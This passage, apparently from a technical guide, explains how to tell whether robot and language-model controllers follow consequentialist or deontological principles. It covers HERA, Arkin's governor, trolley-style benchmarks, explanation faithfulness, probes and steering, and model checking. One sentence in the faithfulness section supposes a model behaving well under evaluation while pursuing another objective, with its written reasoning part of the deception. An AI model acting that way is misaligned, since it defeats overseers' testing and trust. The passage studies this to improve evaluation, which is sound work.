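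Somebody also has to choose numbers for the rules themselves, such as how much certainty counts as "enough certainty" and how many metres count as "close to" a landmark. Arkin and colleagues assume that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, though they acknowledge that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

The governor's default is also a moral choice. When it blocks an action, it substitutes either an acceptable alternative or a "null response", which it treats as always permissible. That is reasonable for a weapon, where the null response is to hold fire. In the hole scenario, a governor with a ban on collisions could replace moving ahead right with standing still, and its program would not take the walker's fall into account. The default implies that allowing harm is never forbidden, but someone who read only the list of prohibitions would miss this.

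### One situation under several principles

HERA, short for "hybrid ethical reasoning agents", is a software library that keeps the description of a situation separate from the principle used to judge it. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) represents a situation as a causal model, which lists the available actions, their possible consequences, equations for what causes what, a utility for each item, and what the agent intends by each action. An ethical principle is a set of logical formulas, which the library checks against the model. The library then returns a verdict and the conditions that the action meets or violates.

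The hole scenario fits this format. Suppose the robot can only go ahead right or stand still. Going ahead right causes a collision with the walker, who falls unless they collide. The collision has a utility of −4 and the fall −10. Lindner and colleagues' examples also count the absence of a harm as a good of equal size, so avoiding the fall is worth +10 and avoiding the collision +4. The robot intends to prevent the fall.

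Under HERA's utilitarian principle, an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total utility. Going ahead right totals −4 + 10 = 6, and standing still totals 4 − 10 = −6. The principle therefore permits going ahead right, despite the collision, and forbids standing still.

HERA can apply the principle of double effect to the same model. This principle comes from Catholic theology and concerns actions with both good and bad effects. The principle permits an action if five conditions hold.

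- The act itself is good or neutral.
- The agent intends no bad consequence.
- The agent intends some good consequence.
- No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
- The direct consequences have a positive total utility.

The rescue fails the fourth condition. In HERA, one event causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Without the collision the walker would have fallen, so the collision, which is bad, is the means of saving her. If the robot instead saved her by pushing a barrier across the hole and bumped into her on the way, the collision would be a side effect, and the principle would permit the action.

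The utilitarian formula contains only the utilities of consequences, and it compares all the available options. The formulas for double effect also contain symbols for intention and causation, and they evaluate an action without reference to its alternatives. Only the last condition of double effect adds up utilities. A program that uses the double-effect formulas can forbid the option with the best outcome, so it is not consequentialist.

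Lindner and colleagues show that it also matters which part of the model a utility is assigned to. In one of their cases, a care robot tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. This is a lie, but it improves his health. A programmer can assign a utility of −1 either to Mr Smith's false belief, which is a consequence, or to the act of lying, which Lindner and colleagues call a deontologist standpoint. Double effect forbids the lie either way, under its first condition if the act is bad and under its fourth if the false belief is bad, because that belief leads to his better health. The utilitarian formula adds up only consequences, so a −1 on the act doesn't affect its result.

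Even a correctly classified program can give surprising verdicts. Another of the three test cases is a boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throws the heaviest passenger into the sea. HERA's version of double effect permits this. He would have drowned anyway, so under the library's definition throwing him overboard does not cause his death. Dennis gives another example, "the smart home that would not evacuate", from Juno, a later program based on HERA. The smart home gives people leaving the house a utility of −1 and people being safe a utility of 10. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) includes the condition that no negative consequence may be the causal means of a positive one. In a fire, people become safe *by* leaving, so this condition rules out evacuation.

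The labels "consequentialist" and "deontological" apply to whichever principle a programmer loads into HERA, not to HERA itself. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) classes it as a hybrid with an unspecified hierarchy. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a robot whose principles give conflicting verdicts could hesitate and ask a human. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) identifies a problem: a human must write the causal models in advance. Whoever writes a model therefore has a good deal of power over the verdict. If the equations had left out the link between the collision and the rescue, the action would have met the fourth condition of double effect.

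The utilities can also change while the robot runs. In an extension of the thought experiment about killing people or baking them a cake, Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that learns what is good from human praise and disapproval. Its degree of belief that baking is permissible starts at 0.5 under both utilitarianism and double effect. After it observes someone praising a cake, the figure rises to 0.8 under double effect but stays at 0.5 under utilitarianism, because killing might still be better. To explain such a robot's verdict, an investigator needs to know its beliefs at the time as well as its formulas.

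### A Kantian test

HERA already includes one version of Immanuel Kant's ethics, the best-known form of deontology. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) describes how the program tests whether a plan treats a person as a means and whether it treats them as an end. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) formalises a different version, the Formula of the Universal Law, under which people may act only on principles they could will everyone to follow.

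The input is a maxim, which combines an action with its purpose. In Olson's main example, Karli considers falsely promising to repay her friend Jan so she can get money for travel. The logic then derives a contradiction.

1. Karli wills a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes false promises to get it. At least one other person wants travel money, so there are false promises in this world.
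2. By assumption, people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, and a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. In this world, then, a false promise brings Karli no money.
3. Karli also wills to act on her own maxim in this world, which commits her to the claim that her false promise does bring her money.
4. She wills both that the promise works and that it does not. The maxim is impermissible.

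The last step makes the procedure deontological, because the verdict depends on whether a contradiction follows. The logic contains no utilities and doesn't compare outcomes. It does contain statements about cause and effect, but a program that predicts consequences is consequentialist only if it ranks them.

Because the purpose is part of the input, the same physical movement can get different verdicts. Olson contrasts Karli cutting Jan to murder her with Karli cutting Jan, a willing patient, in a life-saving operation. If everyone who wanted to save a patient operated, operations would still save patients, so there is no contradiction. The logic would probably also permit the rescue in the hole scenario, because collisions would still stop falls if everyone who wanted to stop a person from falling into a hole collided with her. Robot D's ban and HERA's double effect forbid the rescue, while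 Olson's logic seems to allow it, even though all three are non-consequentialist.

No robot has used the procedure to make decisions so far. Olson supports it with three worked proofs and assumes that something else supplies the maxims, which Olson admits is a serious gap. If "murders Jan" is redescribed as "destroys a collection of cells", which is also true, the logic may permit it. The verdicts also depend heavily on the assumed background facts. The promising example assumes that a single false promise destroys everyone's trust, but Olson notes that real promising survives occasional breaches. A reader of such a program should check who writes the maxims and the background facts, because changing either can reverse a verdict even if the Kantian rule stays the same.

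*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) counts utility maximisation as one of three deontological principles, alongside generalisation and respect for autonomy. On this view, a line of code that maximises utility could belong to a deontological program. Under the definitions used here, the line is consequentialist only if it can determine the verdict by itself. If an action must also pass the other two tests, the program may forbid the action with the best outcome.

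### Both theories under uncertainty

Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, try to apply a ban and a calculation together when outcomes are uncertain, which none of the procedures so far shows how to do. They use a method from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which the decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and considers whether the decision was still defensible.

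The program takes as input the available actions, the possible outcomes of each with their probabilities, a set of utilities and a set of forbidden states. It compares every outcome of each action with every outcome of the others. An outcome is "attacked" if, by some principle, another action's outcome is better and the first action did not have better prospects beforehand. For utilitarianism, a better outcome has more utility, and better prospects mean higher expected utility. For a ban, a better outcome has no violation, and better prospects mean a lower probability of violation. An action's acceptability is 1 minus the total probability of its attacked outcomes, and the program returns the action with the highest acceptability.

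Kolker and colleagues test it on a university library system that could recommend a useful book to a student, but only by using data on what other students have borrowed. The student has a 0.54 chance of passing a test with the recommendation and a 0.3 chance without it. If the system recommends the book, there is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out. When passing has a utility of 1 and the other students finding out has a utility of 0, the program recommends the book. Changing the second utility to −5 lowers the expected utility of recommending to 0.54 − 0.25 = 0.29, just below 0.3, so the program doesn't recommend the book, even though it still applies the same theory.

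They then return to the first set of utilities and add a ban on misusing data. Recommending the book always breaks the ban, so all its outcomes are attacked and its acceptability is 0. Ignoring the book still has one attacked outcome, in which the student fails. That outcome has a probability of 0.7, so ignoring the book has an acceptability of 0.3, and the program chooses it.

The published pseudocode does not quite match this account. When the two theories attack opposite sides of the same pair of outcomes, the pseudocode records no attack, so ignoring the book would have an acceptability of 1. The choice here is the same in both versions, but anyone checking how the system resolves conflicts would need to know which version was running.

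This method has more difficulty with a conflict between theories when the outcomes are certain. Suppose the robot in the hole scenario can collide or stand still, and its utilities favour the collision but a ban forbids it. Each outcome loses to the other under one of the theories. Both actions score 0 if the attacks count and 1 if they cancel out, so they tie either way. The program's last line returns an action with the highest score, and standard implementations choose the first such action in the list, so the order of the list would determine whether the walker falls.

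### How the program resolves conflicts

A robot with a single rule is easy to classify. Classification is harder when a robot has two rules that it cannot obey at the same time, such as a ban on collisions and a duty to rescue. Programmers can resolve the conflict by ranking the rules, weighing them against each other, or writing an exception into one of them. Any of these methods could make the robot collide in the hole scenario, so an observer may not be able to tell from its behaviour which one it uses, but the method affects how the robot should be classified.

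If the rules have a fixed order, the program applies the higher rule first and uses the lower one only to choose among the remaining actions. If the rules are duties about the robot's own acts, the result is deontological. The consequence engine also has a fixed order, but it ranks harms to different victims. Asimov's laws show how easily the two kinds of ordering get mixed up. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* calls the laws "the most straightforward consequential framework", although they are written as duties. The first law bans both injuring people and letting them come to harm, but doesn't rank the two bans. A programmer who ranks them as separate duties gets something like robot D, and one who merges them into "minimise harm to humans" gets the consequence engine.

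A program that weighs rules attaches a penalty to each broken rule and picks the action with the lowest total, as robot C's does. Enough violations of one rule can then outweigh a violation of any other. This suggests consequentialism but doesn't establish it, because W. D. Ross, whom philosophers usually class as a deontologist, also thought that conflicting duties have to be weighed against each other. A reader can also check whose collisions the total includes. The program is consequentialist if it counts every robot's collisions equally. If it counts only the robot's own, its ranking of actions is agent-relative, and whether to call it consequentialist is disputed. Weighing also requires a common scale. Kolker and colleagues mention a system in which ethical theories vote on each action. Its designers struggled to compare utilitarian scores with verdicts of permissible or impermissible.

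Some programs both rank ethical concerns and count violations. Dennis describes one that could, for example, rank killing as worse than stealing and stealing as worse than lying. For each of two plans, it finds the worst concern that only that plan violates, and it chooses the plan whose worst concern is less serious. If the two are equally serious, it chooses the plan with fewer violations. One theft is therefore worse than any number of lies, and two lies are worse than one. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft turns left and damages itself and airport equipment, rather than turn right and risk hitting people or continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft.

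An exception clause can leave a rule in force or replace it. "Never collide with a person unless this stops her from falling" is still a rule, because the exception covers a particular kind of case. "Never collide with a person unless this causes less harm than every alternative" makes every case depend on a full comparison of outcomes, so the program is consequentialist about collisions despite the word "never". In real code, the exception may be a call to a function in another file, which the reader has to open to see what the exception covers.

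| System | What it evaluates | Deciding step | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | Predicted harm from every action | Keeps the lowest sum, humans first | Consequentialist |
| Arkin's governor | One proposed action | One true prohibition blocks it | Deontological, with a utilitarian calculation inside the limits |
| HERA, utilitarian principle | Total utility of every option | No alternative has a higher total | Consequentialist |
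| HERA, double effect | Intentions, causes and utilities of one action | No bad consequence may be a means to a good one | Non-consequentialist, with one utilitarian condition |
| Olson's logic | An action and its purpose | A contradiction makes it impermissible | Deontological |
| Hypothetical retrospection | Pairs of possible outcomes | Highest probability of an unattacked outcome | Depends on the principles loaded |

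Someone reading a robot's program to identify its principle can look for the following.

- **Missing options.** Find where the program generates its list of actions, and check whether a rule has already removed some.
- **Comparison.** See whether the verdict on an action depends on the outcomes of the alternatives or only on the action itself.
- **Variables.** Note whether the deciding lines use only outcomes, or also intentions, causes, purposes or the identity of the agent.
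- **Scope.** Check whose harms and whose violations each sum includes, and how far ahead the simulation runs. The 2014 robots looked 10 seconds ahead.
- **Weights.** Work out whether the largest possible gain on one term can ever outweigh the smallest possible loss on another. If it can't, the weights act as a strict order.
- **Exceptions.** Follow every "unless" to the code that evaluates it.
- **Defaults and ties.** Find out what the robot does when every action is forbidden, when a principle gives no verdict, and when several actions pass. Kolker and colleagues cite a version of HERA that falls back on utilitarianism to choose between actions its main theory treats as equally valid.

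## Inferring the principle of a learned controller

Reading a learned controller's code does not help much in identifying its principles. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and its behavior depends on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Even a small language model has billions of weights. No single weight or line of code sets a score for a collision or bans one. An evaluator therefore has to use the controller's choices, its stated reasons, and the activity inside the network as it computes an answer to infer whether the controller weighs outcomes or follows rules. So far, nearly all of this evidence comes from text or simulation.

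### Choices

A controller's choices matter most because they affect people, but those choices are ambiguous, as robots C and D showed. A trained network adds more possible explanations, because it may have learned a habit that belongs to no moral theory, such as doing nothing or choosing the first option in a list.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh et al., 2026) tested choices that take several steps to carry out. Its 98 scenarios are based on the trolley problem, a set of thought experiments in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes at the cost of other lives. A simulated robot moves across a grid towards a goal. It can pull levers that redirect trolleys, or push people, animals and other robots one square, and it has to act before the trolley arrives. The robots learned by trial and error with numerical rewards (reinforcement learning).

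Rosen and colleagues score each robot against a ranked list of norms. In one scenario, a trolley will kill five people unless the robot pulls a lever, which makes the trolley kill three others instead, or pushes a bystander onto the track, which kills only him. The two norms are to minimise harm and to avoid personal harm. A choice that leads to *d* deaths scores 1 − *d*/5 on minimising harm. Pushing the bystander scores 0 on avoiding personal harm, and any other choice scores 1. The total is the average of the two scores, with a weight of 200 for the higher-ranked norm and 1 for the lower.

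| Robot's choice | Deaths | Total if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Total if minimising harm ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The scenario separates the two rankings well, since pushing has the highest total under one and the lowest under the other, but the total can still be misleading. If avoiding personal harm ranks first, a robot that does nothing scores 0.995, even though it could have saved two more people without pushing anyone. The published results may show a similar problem. In a scenario where the robot could also sacrifice itself, a robot that moved at random scored 0.955 under a ranking of this kind, probably because random movements seldom end in a push. A robot that had learned to keep its violations below a limit scored only 0.849. A tester therefore needs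 to see the robot's choices as well as its average score.

Training a robot towards a ranking of norms did not ensure that it learned the whole ranking. Robots that received the task reward minus a penalty for violating norms scored highest in every combination of scenario and ranking that Rosen and colleagues tabulated. In the classic lever scenario, for example, they scored 0.935, against 0.037 for robots that received the task reward alone. When the target ranking combined two norms, avoiding personal harm to people and minimising the number of people harmed, these robots were perfect at the first. Robots trained towards the same ranking with a limit on violations were instead nearly perfect at the second. An engineer who knows the training target therefore still has to test which norms the robot acts on.

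*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closer to how a robot might use a language model. Nine models made 7,201 decisions about whether to run over an animal with machinery or accept a cost to avoid it, and their kill rates varied widely. They ran over wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests that they were protecting property more than animals. This counts against a principle of minimising animal deaths, which predicts no such difference. But the pattern does not show whether the models applied consequentialism or deontology, because it fits both a ranking that counts lost property as a harm and a rule against damaging the owner's property.

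The models almost always ran over the animals once the testers removed references to moral expectations from the instructions. A language model therefore has no settled decision procedure independent of the instructions that the robot's makers give it, so a test result applies to the model and those instructions together.

### Stated reasons

Unlike a small network that steers wheels, a language model can also explain its choices. To study such explanations, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave 640 short dilemmas to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers (*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, 2025). In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail, and the car will kill one of two groups of one to five people. The groups differ in age, gender, social status or fitness. The model has to choose whom to save and give its reasoning.

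After reading about 100 answers, Samway and colleagues drew up a list of 16 reasons and assigned eight to each theory.

| Reasons they class as consequentialist | Reasons they class as deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the greatest number | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save those with longer to live | Choose at random |
| Save those who will contribute more to society | Follow the law |
| Save those who have contributed more in the past | Save the more vulnerable |
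| Save those with more dependents | Save the underprivileged |
| Save those whose survival would inspire others | Save the innocent before wrongdoers |
| Save the stronger, who are likelier to survive | Count the well-being of animals |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone has a better chance | Save humans before animals |

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each answer with one or more of these reasons. The balance between the theories is the proportion of consequentialist labels minus the proportion of deontological ones. It runs from −1, where every label is deontological, to +1, where every label is consequentialist. An answer that mentions life expectancy, equality and a random choice has a balance of 1/3 − 2/3, or about −0.33.

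Samway and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators. Precision, the share of the judge's labels that the annotators also gave, was 0.845. Recall, the share of the annotators' labels that the judge also gave, was 0.859. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.820. It is lower than both, so it is presumably an average over answers or labels. The agreement is good for a task with 16 overlapping categories, but the comparison used answers from only two models, and both had reasoned before deciding. It does not establish that the judge is equally accurate on explanations that follow a decision.

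That matters because the main result compares a condition in which the models reasoned and then decided with one in which they decided and then explained.

| Measure, averaged over models | Reasoning first | Decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Balance, all dilemmas | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Balance, age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Balance, gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Balance, social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Balance, fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
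| How far they saved the larger group (0 = never, 1 = always) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues conclude that reasoning before a decision leans deontological and explanations after it lean consequentialist. Their averages support a shift toward consequentialism better than they support calling the earlier reasoning deontological, because its average of 0.052 is close to an even split and slightly consequentialist. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed to the shift. The models had to write under the heading "Scratchpad" when they reasoned first and "Reasoning" when they decided first, because most ignored the requested order if the heading stayed the same.

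The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that stated reasons reveal the principle. When the models reasoned before choosing, they gave fewer consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group more often. Someone who saw only the reasons would have expected them to save it less often.

Every model also gave more deontological reasons when the groups were equal in size and more consequentialist ones when they were unequal, and the gap was wider in models with higher scores on a general knowledge test. Samway and colleagues take this to mean that models adapt their ethical framework to the situation. But a model that applies a single principle could show the same pattern. Suppose it always saves the greatest number and picks at random if the numbers are equal. If the choice is between five people and one, its reason will be the number of lives, which counts as consequentialist.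 If the choice is between two people and two others, its reasons will be equality and random choice, which both count as deontological.

### Which theory a reason belongs to

Several of the 16 reasons on the list could be classified the other way. Saving the more vulnerable is listed as deontological, and someone may regard it as a duty whatever the outcome. But a consequentialist can also give priority to vulnerable people, because they would suffer more or because she considers an outcome better when the worst off do well. A similar reason, saving the weaker so that everyone has a better chance, is listed as consequentialist.

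Past contributions raise the opposite problem. Saving a retired doctor because of the patients she once treated rewards her for what she did and does not improve the future. Saving the innocent before wrongdoers also responds to what people have done, yet the list puts the two reasons under different theories. Equality is ambiguous too, because utilitarians count each person's happiness equally. Samway and colleagues found that models which appealed to equality more often also saved the larger group more often, which makes sense if treating people as equals means counting how many are saved.

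One of their published examples shows how much the result depends on the labels. A model had to choose between two homeless people and two executives. It wrote that a coin flip would be preferable but that it would save the homeless people, because they might lack the resources to recover from an injury. All four of the judge's labels were deontological, so the balance was −1. Yet the reason that settled the choice concerned what would happen to people after the crash.

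Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory, depending on the context. *Where Paths Split* (2026), which describes a method for shifting models between the two theories, also acknowledges that it is hard to quantify how deontological or utilitarian a free-text answer is, even with human annotators. The 16 labels are therefore more informative than the balance between the theories, because they show which considerations appear in a model's output, and a tester can turn these into predictions without deciding which theory each one belongs to.

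### Whether the reasons caused the choice

Even a correctly labelled reason may not be the one that produced the choice. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is consistent with the process behind the decision. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, so an explanation that comes after the decision cannot have caused it, and at best both come from the same computation.

There is good evidence that reasoning before a choice can affect it. In the study by Samway and colleagues, it led models to save more people, and in *HarvestBench*, models ran over many more animals when the testers switched reasoning off. But this does not show that the text gives the real reason. In another published example, a model choosing between five men and five homeless people wrote that it might be marginally preferable to save the group of higher social standing, then chose the homeless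 people. In a third, a model called the choice between two criminals and two women essentially random and took "the first group as presented". If it did the same whenever it called a choice random, its actual principle in those cases would be to take option A.

Samway and colleagues found that reasons given before a decision generally correlated much more strongly with how often models saved the larger group than reasons given afterwards. They suggest that reasoning in advance is more faithful, but say they cannot establish causality. Models that mention the number of lives more often also save more lives, but this correlation across models doesn't show that the mention produced the choice in any particular answer. Samway and colleagues also cite earlier work by Turpin and colleagues and by Paul and colleagues, who found that models do not consistently base their answers on the reasoning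 they write out. A model could also behave well under evaluation while pursuing some other objective, and its written reasoning might then be part of the deception. A tester can read this reasoning only if the developer makes it available, as the developers of the six specialised reasoning models in the study did.

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being a transcript of the computation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict what they will do in similar cases. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and has to guess the model's new answer. The predictor does this with and without the model's explanation, and the benefit of the explanation is

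gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

If predictors are right in 60 per cent of cases without explanations and 75 per cent with them, the gain is 15 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) makes this comparison in two phases, so the predictor commits to a guess before seeing the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors and treats the result as a measure of how useful an explanation is.

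This is a sensible way to use stated reasons, because it tests explanations against the robot's choices. But a false explanation can also produce a gain. Suppose robot C lets a walker fall and explains that it must never collide with a person. Someone who believes this will predict its choices correctly unless more than 100 people are at risk. The gain is evidence for the stated principle only if a rival principle would lead to a different choice in some of the changed questions.

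### Internal representations

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, researchers can look inside the network instead. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the activations to test whether this changes the model's answers.

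*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) used both methods on three models with seven to eight billion weights. Half the questions asked whether an action was acceptable given a certain rule, and half whether it was acceptable given its effects on those involved. In each model, a direction in the activations separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly. This direction was nearly independent of the one that separated actions to permit from actions to forbid. Pushing the activations along the first direction also changed the model's judgements.

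In Shi's view, the models had distinguished "two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory", so Shi does not conclude that they contain a deontological mode and a consequentialist one. Three results support this. On 32 newly written questions, the probe recognised the kind of question only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a simple keyword search. Removing the direction from the activations had almost no selective effect, so the models did not depend on it. On neutral questions, which mentioned neither rules nor consequences, a model's position along the direction did not correlate with the style of reasoning it then used (*r* = −0.056).

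Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, added a control that earlier steering studies had lacked. They built one vector from instructions to apply Kantian ethics and another, in the same way, from instructions to apply utilitarianism. They then scored every answer for both theories, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *K*(*v*) and *U*(*v*) be the Kantian and utilitarian scores when the researchers add vector *v*. The measure is

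½ [*K*(Kantian vector) − *K*(utilitarian vector) + *U*(utilitarian vector) − *U*(Kantian vector)].

If the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score from 0.3 to 0.5, this doesn't show that it works, because the utilitarian vector may raise the score just as much. If the two vectors also have equal effects on the utilitarian score, the measure is 0. Xu and Sun found something close to this in three models. The measure stayed below 1/12, the smallest difference they considered useful, in every configuration of the main experiment. Sometimes the two vectors led to the same answer word for word. Instructing a model to apply one of the theories, by contrast, raised that theory's score and lowered the other's.

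This happens because the two vectors are mostly the same. The part that distinguishes Kantian from utilitarian ethics makes up only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length, and the rest corresponds to a request to apply some ethical framework. The method can separate two targets, since vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone pushed answers in different directions. The main experiment used only eight dilemmas, though its central result held on 24 more.

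A probe built to detect deontology in a robot's network might respond whenever the robot considers any ethical question. A claim that the network contains a particular principle therefore needs a comparison with a probe for the competing principle, built and tested in the same way. Some current results are also technically fragile. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes to detect a mixture of five ethical frameworks at each step of a model's reasoning, and in one model the probes for 23 layers failed too badly to support any claim. For now, internal evidence can suggest hypotheses about a controller's principle, but it can't confirm one without tests of behaviour.

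### Whether a trained-in framework carries over

The makers of a learned controller know what they trained it on, which an outside tester may not. If a model trained to apply an ethical theory in some situations also applied it in others, the training record would be useful evidence.

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee et al., 2026) tested this on a language model with seven billion weights. The researchers wrote four constitutions, or sets of principles: consequentialist, deontological, virtue-ethical, and one for an assistant that defers to humans. The original model answered harmful requests, another model criticised and rewrote the answers according to a constitution, and the researchers trained copies of the original on the rewritten answers. The training data covered a broad range of harmful requests for some copies, and only harassment or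 only illegal acts for others.

The trained models' refusals did not reveal their ethical theory. All of the models were much safer than the original, and with broad training the consequentialist and deontological versions did not differ significantly in general safety. Under both theories, a model should usually refuse to help a burglar, for example. Del Pinal and colleagues therefore also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about moral beliefs and dispositions, such as having a duty to follow moral rules without considering the consequences. The training had not directly covered any of these statements.

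Consequentialist training made a model agree more with utilitarian statements and less with deontological ones, and deontological training did the reverse. This held even with narrow training, which covered only one category of harmful request. Del Pinal and colleagues scored each model out of 8, based on how its agreement with the theory it was trained on ranked against its agreement with the other theories and against the other models' agreement with that theory. The consequentialist model scored 8 with broad training and 7 with narrow training, and the deontological model scored 6 and 8. The deferential models scored only 4 and 5. The virtue-ethics models scored 8 both times, but this is less informative because the original model already tended to agree with virtue ethics.

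These findings make it more plausible that a framework can carry over from a narrow set of examples to new questions. However, they concern what a model endorses, not what it does. A model may endorse following rules whatever the consequences and still push the bystander in front of the trolley. The ratings are also based on rank, so a model that scored 8 came first in both comparisons but may not have agreed strongly with its theory. A training record is a good reason to include a principle among the hypotheses, but the principle still has to be tested.

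### A test protocol

A learned controller's choices, stated reasons and internal activations are evidence that it applies a principle only to the extent that rival principles predict something different. A test can therefore use cases where the principles' predictions differ.

1. Fix what the test covers: the version of the model, its instructions, and the form in which it receives information about the scene.
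2. Write each rival hypothesis as a procedure that returns an action in every case, including ties and conflicts between rules. "The robot is deontological" is too vague to test. "It never collides with a person, and otherwise minimises falls" is precise enough.
3. Include at least one hypothesis that has nothing to do with ethics, such as a preference for the first option.
4. Choose cases on which the hypotheses disagree, and write down what each one predicts before running any of them.
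5. Run the cases. Record what the controller took the scene to be, so that a failure of perception does not count as a moral choice.
6. Discard or revise the hypotheses that fail, and test the survivors on new cases that played no part in the revision.

Suppose that in the hole scenario a language model controls the robot and receives a list of two options, to rescue the walker or to stand still. A collision scores 4 and a fall 10, as before. One hypothesis is that the robot minimises total harm, and another is that it never collides with a person. A third is that it attempts a rescue only if the principle of double effect permits it, which allows a collision as a side effect of the rescue but not as the means. The last is that it takes the first option on the list.

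| Case | Minimises harm | Never collides | Double effect | Takes the first option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The collision itself stops the fall; rescue comes first on the list | Rescues | Stands still | Stands still | Rescues |
| The same, but standing still comes first | Rescues | Stands still | Stands still | Stands still |
| A barrier stops the fall, but the robot bumps into the walker on the way; standing still comes first | Rescues | Stands still | Rescues | Stands still |

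No two columns are the same, so any consistent set of three choices excludes at least three of the four hypotheses. The first case alone can't distinguish a robot that minimises harm from one that takes the first option, and the last two alone can't distinguish a robot that never collides from one that takes the first option. If the robot's choices match none of the columns, all four hypotheses are wrong and the tester has to think of others.

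A match on three cases is weak evidence, because a tester can easily find some principle that fits three choices already made. To guard against this, the new cases in the last step should involve different people, objects and places from the original ones, while the hypotheses should still predict different choices. For example, a hospital robot might be able to stop a patient from falling down the stairs only by knocking into her with a trolley. If the tester has estimated the robot's scores from earlier choices, the new cases should also involve different numbers of people, to test those estimates.

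The number of correct predictions means little unless it is compared with that of other hypotheses. If a hypothesis correctly predicts 36 of 40 new choices, but the robot stood still in 36 of the 40 cases, the hypothesis that it always stands still does just as well. The tester should choose cases so that every simple hypothesis of this kind is wrong in about half of them, and should report the results of both the best hypothesis and the next best. If the controller samples its outputs at random, the hypotheses have to predict how often it will take each action.

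The tester can use the robot's stated reasons as a source of hypotheses. If the robot explains that it stood still because it must not use a person as a means, she can add double effect to the list and look for a case like the barrier. To measure how much the explanations help, she can have one group of people predict the new choices with them and another group without them. Researchers can also draw hypotheses from probes and steering, provided they build a probe or a vector for the rival principle as well.

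Some of the cases should run on the robot itself. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), an audit of research on embodied agents that use language, notes that explanations in language can make such a system easier to inspect but do not guarantee that it will avoid collisions or act safely. A model that reliably chooses the rescue in text may still fail to carry it out, so only trials with the complete robot can establish whether the robot acts on the model's principle.

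## Proving that the principle governs every choice

Even if robot D avoids collisions in 10,000 trials, a fault in its program may still cause one in the next trial. When programmers have written a robot's decision procedure explicitly, engineers can try to prove that the robot follows its principle in every situation, including those nobody has thought to test. The main method is model checking, an automatic search through all possible executions of a program for one that violates a stated property.

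### How model checking works

Model checking suits robots whose high-level decisions come from a separate program, called an agent. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes an agent with beliefs (its information about the world, which may be wrong), goals, and plans for reaching them. In one example, an agent whose goal is to eat, and which believes that it has money but no food, goes to the shop, buys food, goes home and eats. A goal that the agent is pursuing is called an intention. The agent decides where to go, and ordinary control software does the driving.

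This separation makes an exhaustive search possible. A distance sensor can return an almost endless range of values, but the agent usually receives only a signal of whether the distance has fallen below a limit. The agent therefore moves between distinct states, which a computer can list. The search for an agent in the hole scenario would go as follows.

1. Engineers list everything the agent could perceive, such as that the walker is in danger or that the path to her is clear.
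2. The model checker runs the agent's program. Wherever a perception could arrive, it splits the run into one branch where it arrives and one where it doesn't. Two such perceptions give four branches.
3. It follows every branch through the agent's reasoning to an action, after which new perceptions may arrive and the run splits again.
4. In each state, it compares the agent's beliefs, intentions and actions with the property.
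5. If a state violates the property, the checker returns the run that led there as a counterexample. If it exhausts all the branches without finding one, the property holds for every execution it covered.

Fisher and his co-authors use a checker called Agent Java PathFinder, which runs the agent's actual program instead of a simplified model of it. The checker also branches at each random choice in the program, so a proof can hold even if the program is not deterministic.

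A failed proof can also reveal bugs. When the same researchers tried to prove that a satellite's agent would always return to its path after a fault, they found several. In one, an instruction to move elsewhere arrived during the repair, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

### Stating a principle as a property

Engineers write properties in a logic with a few special symbols. □ means "at every moment from now on", ◇ means "at some later moment", B means "the agent believes" and I means "the agent intends". Fisher and colleagues give a general form for avoiding bad outcomes:

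B(*p* ⇒ ◇*bad*) ⇒ ¬I *p*

If the agent believes that achieving *p* would eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend *p*. To add an ethical principle, somebody replaces *bad* with something specific.

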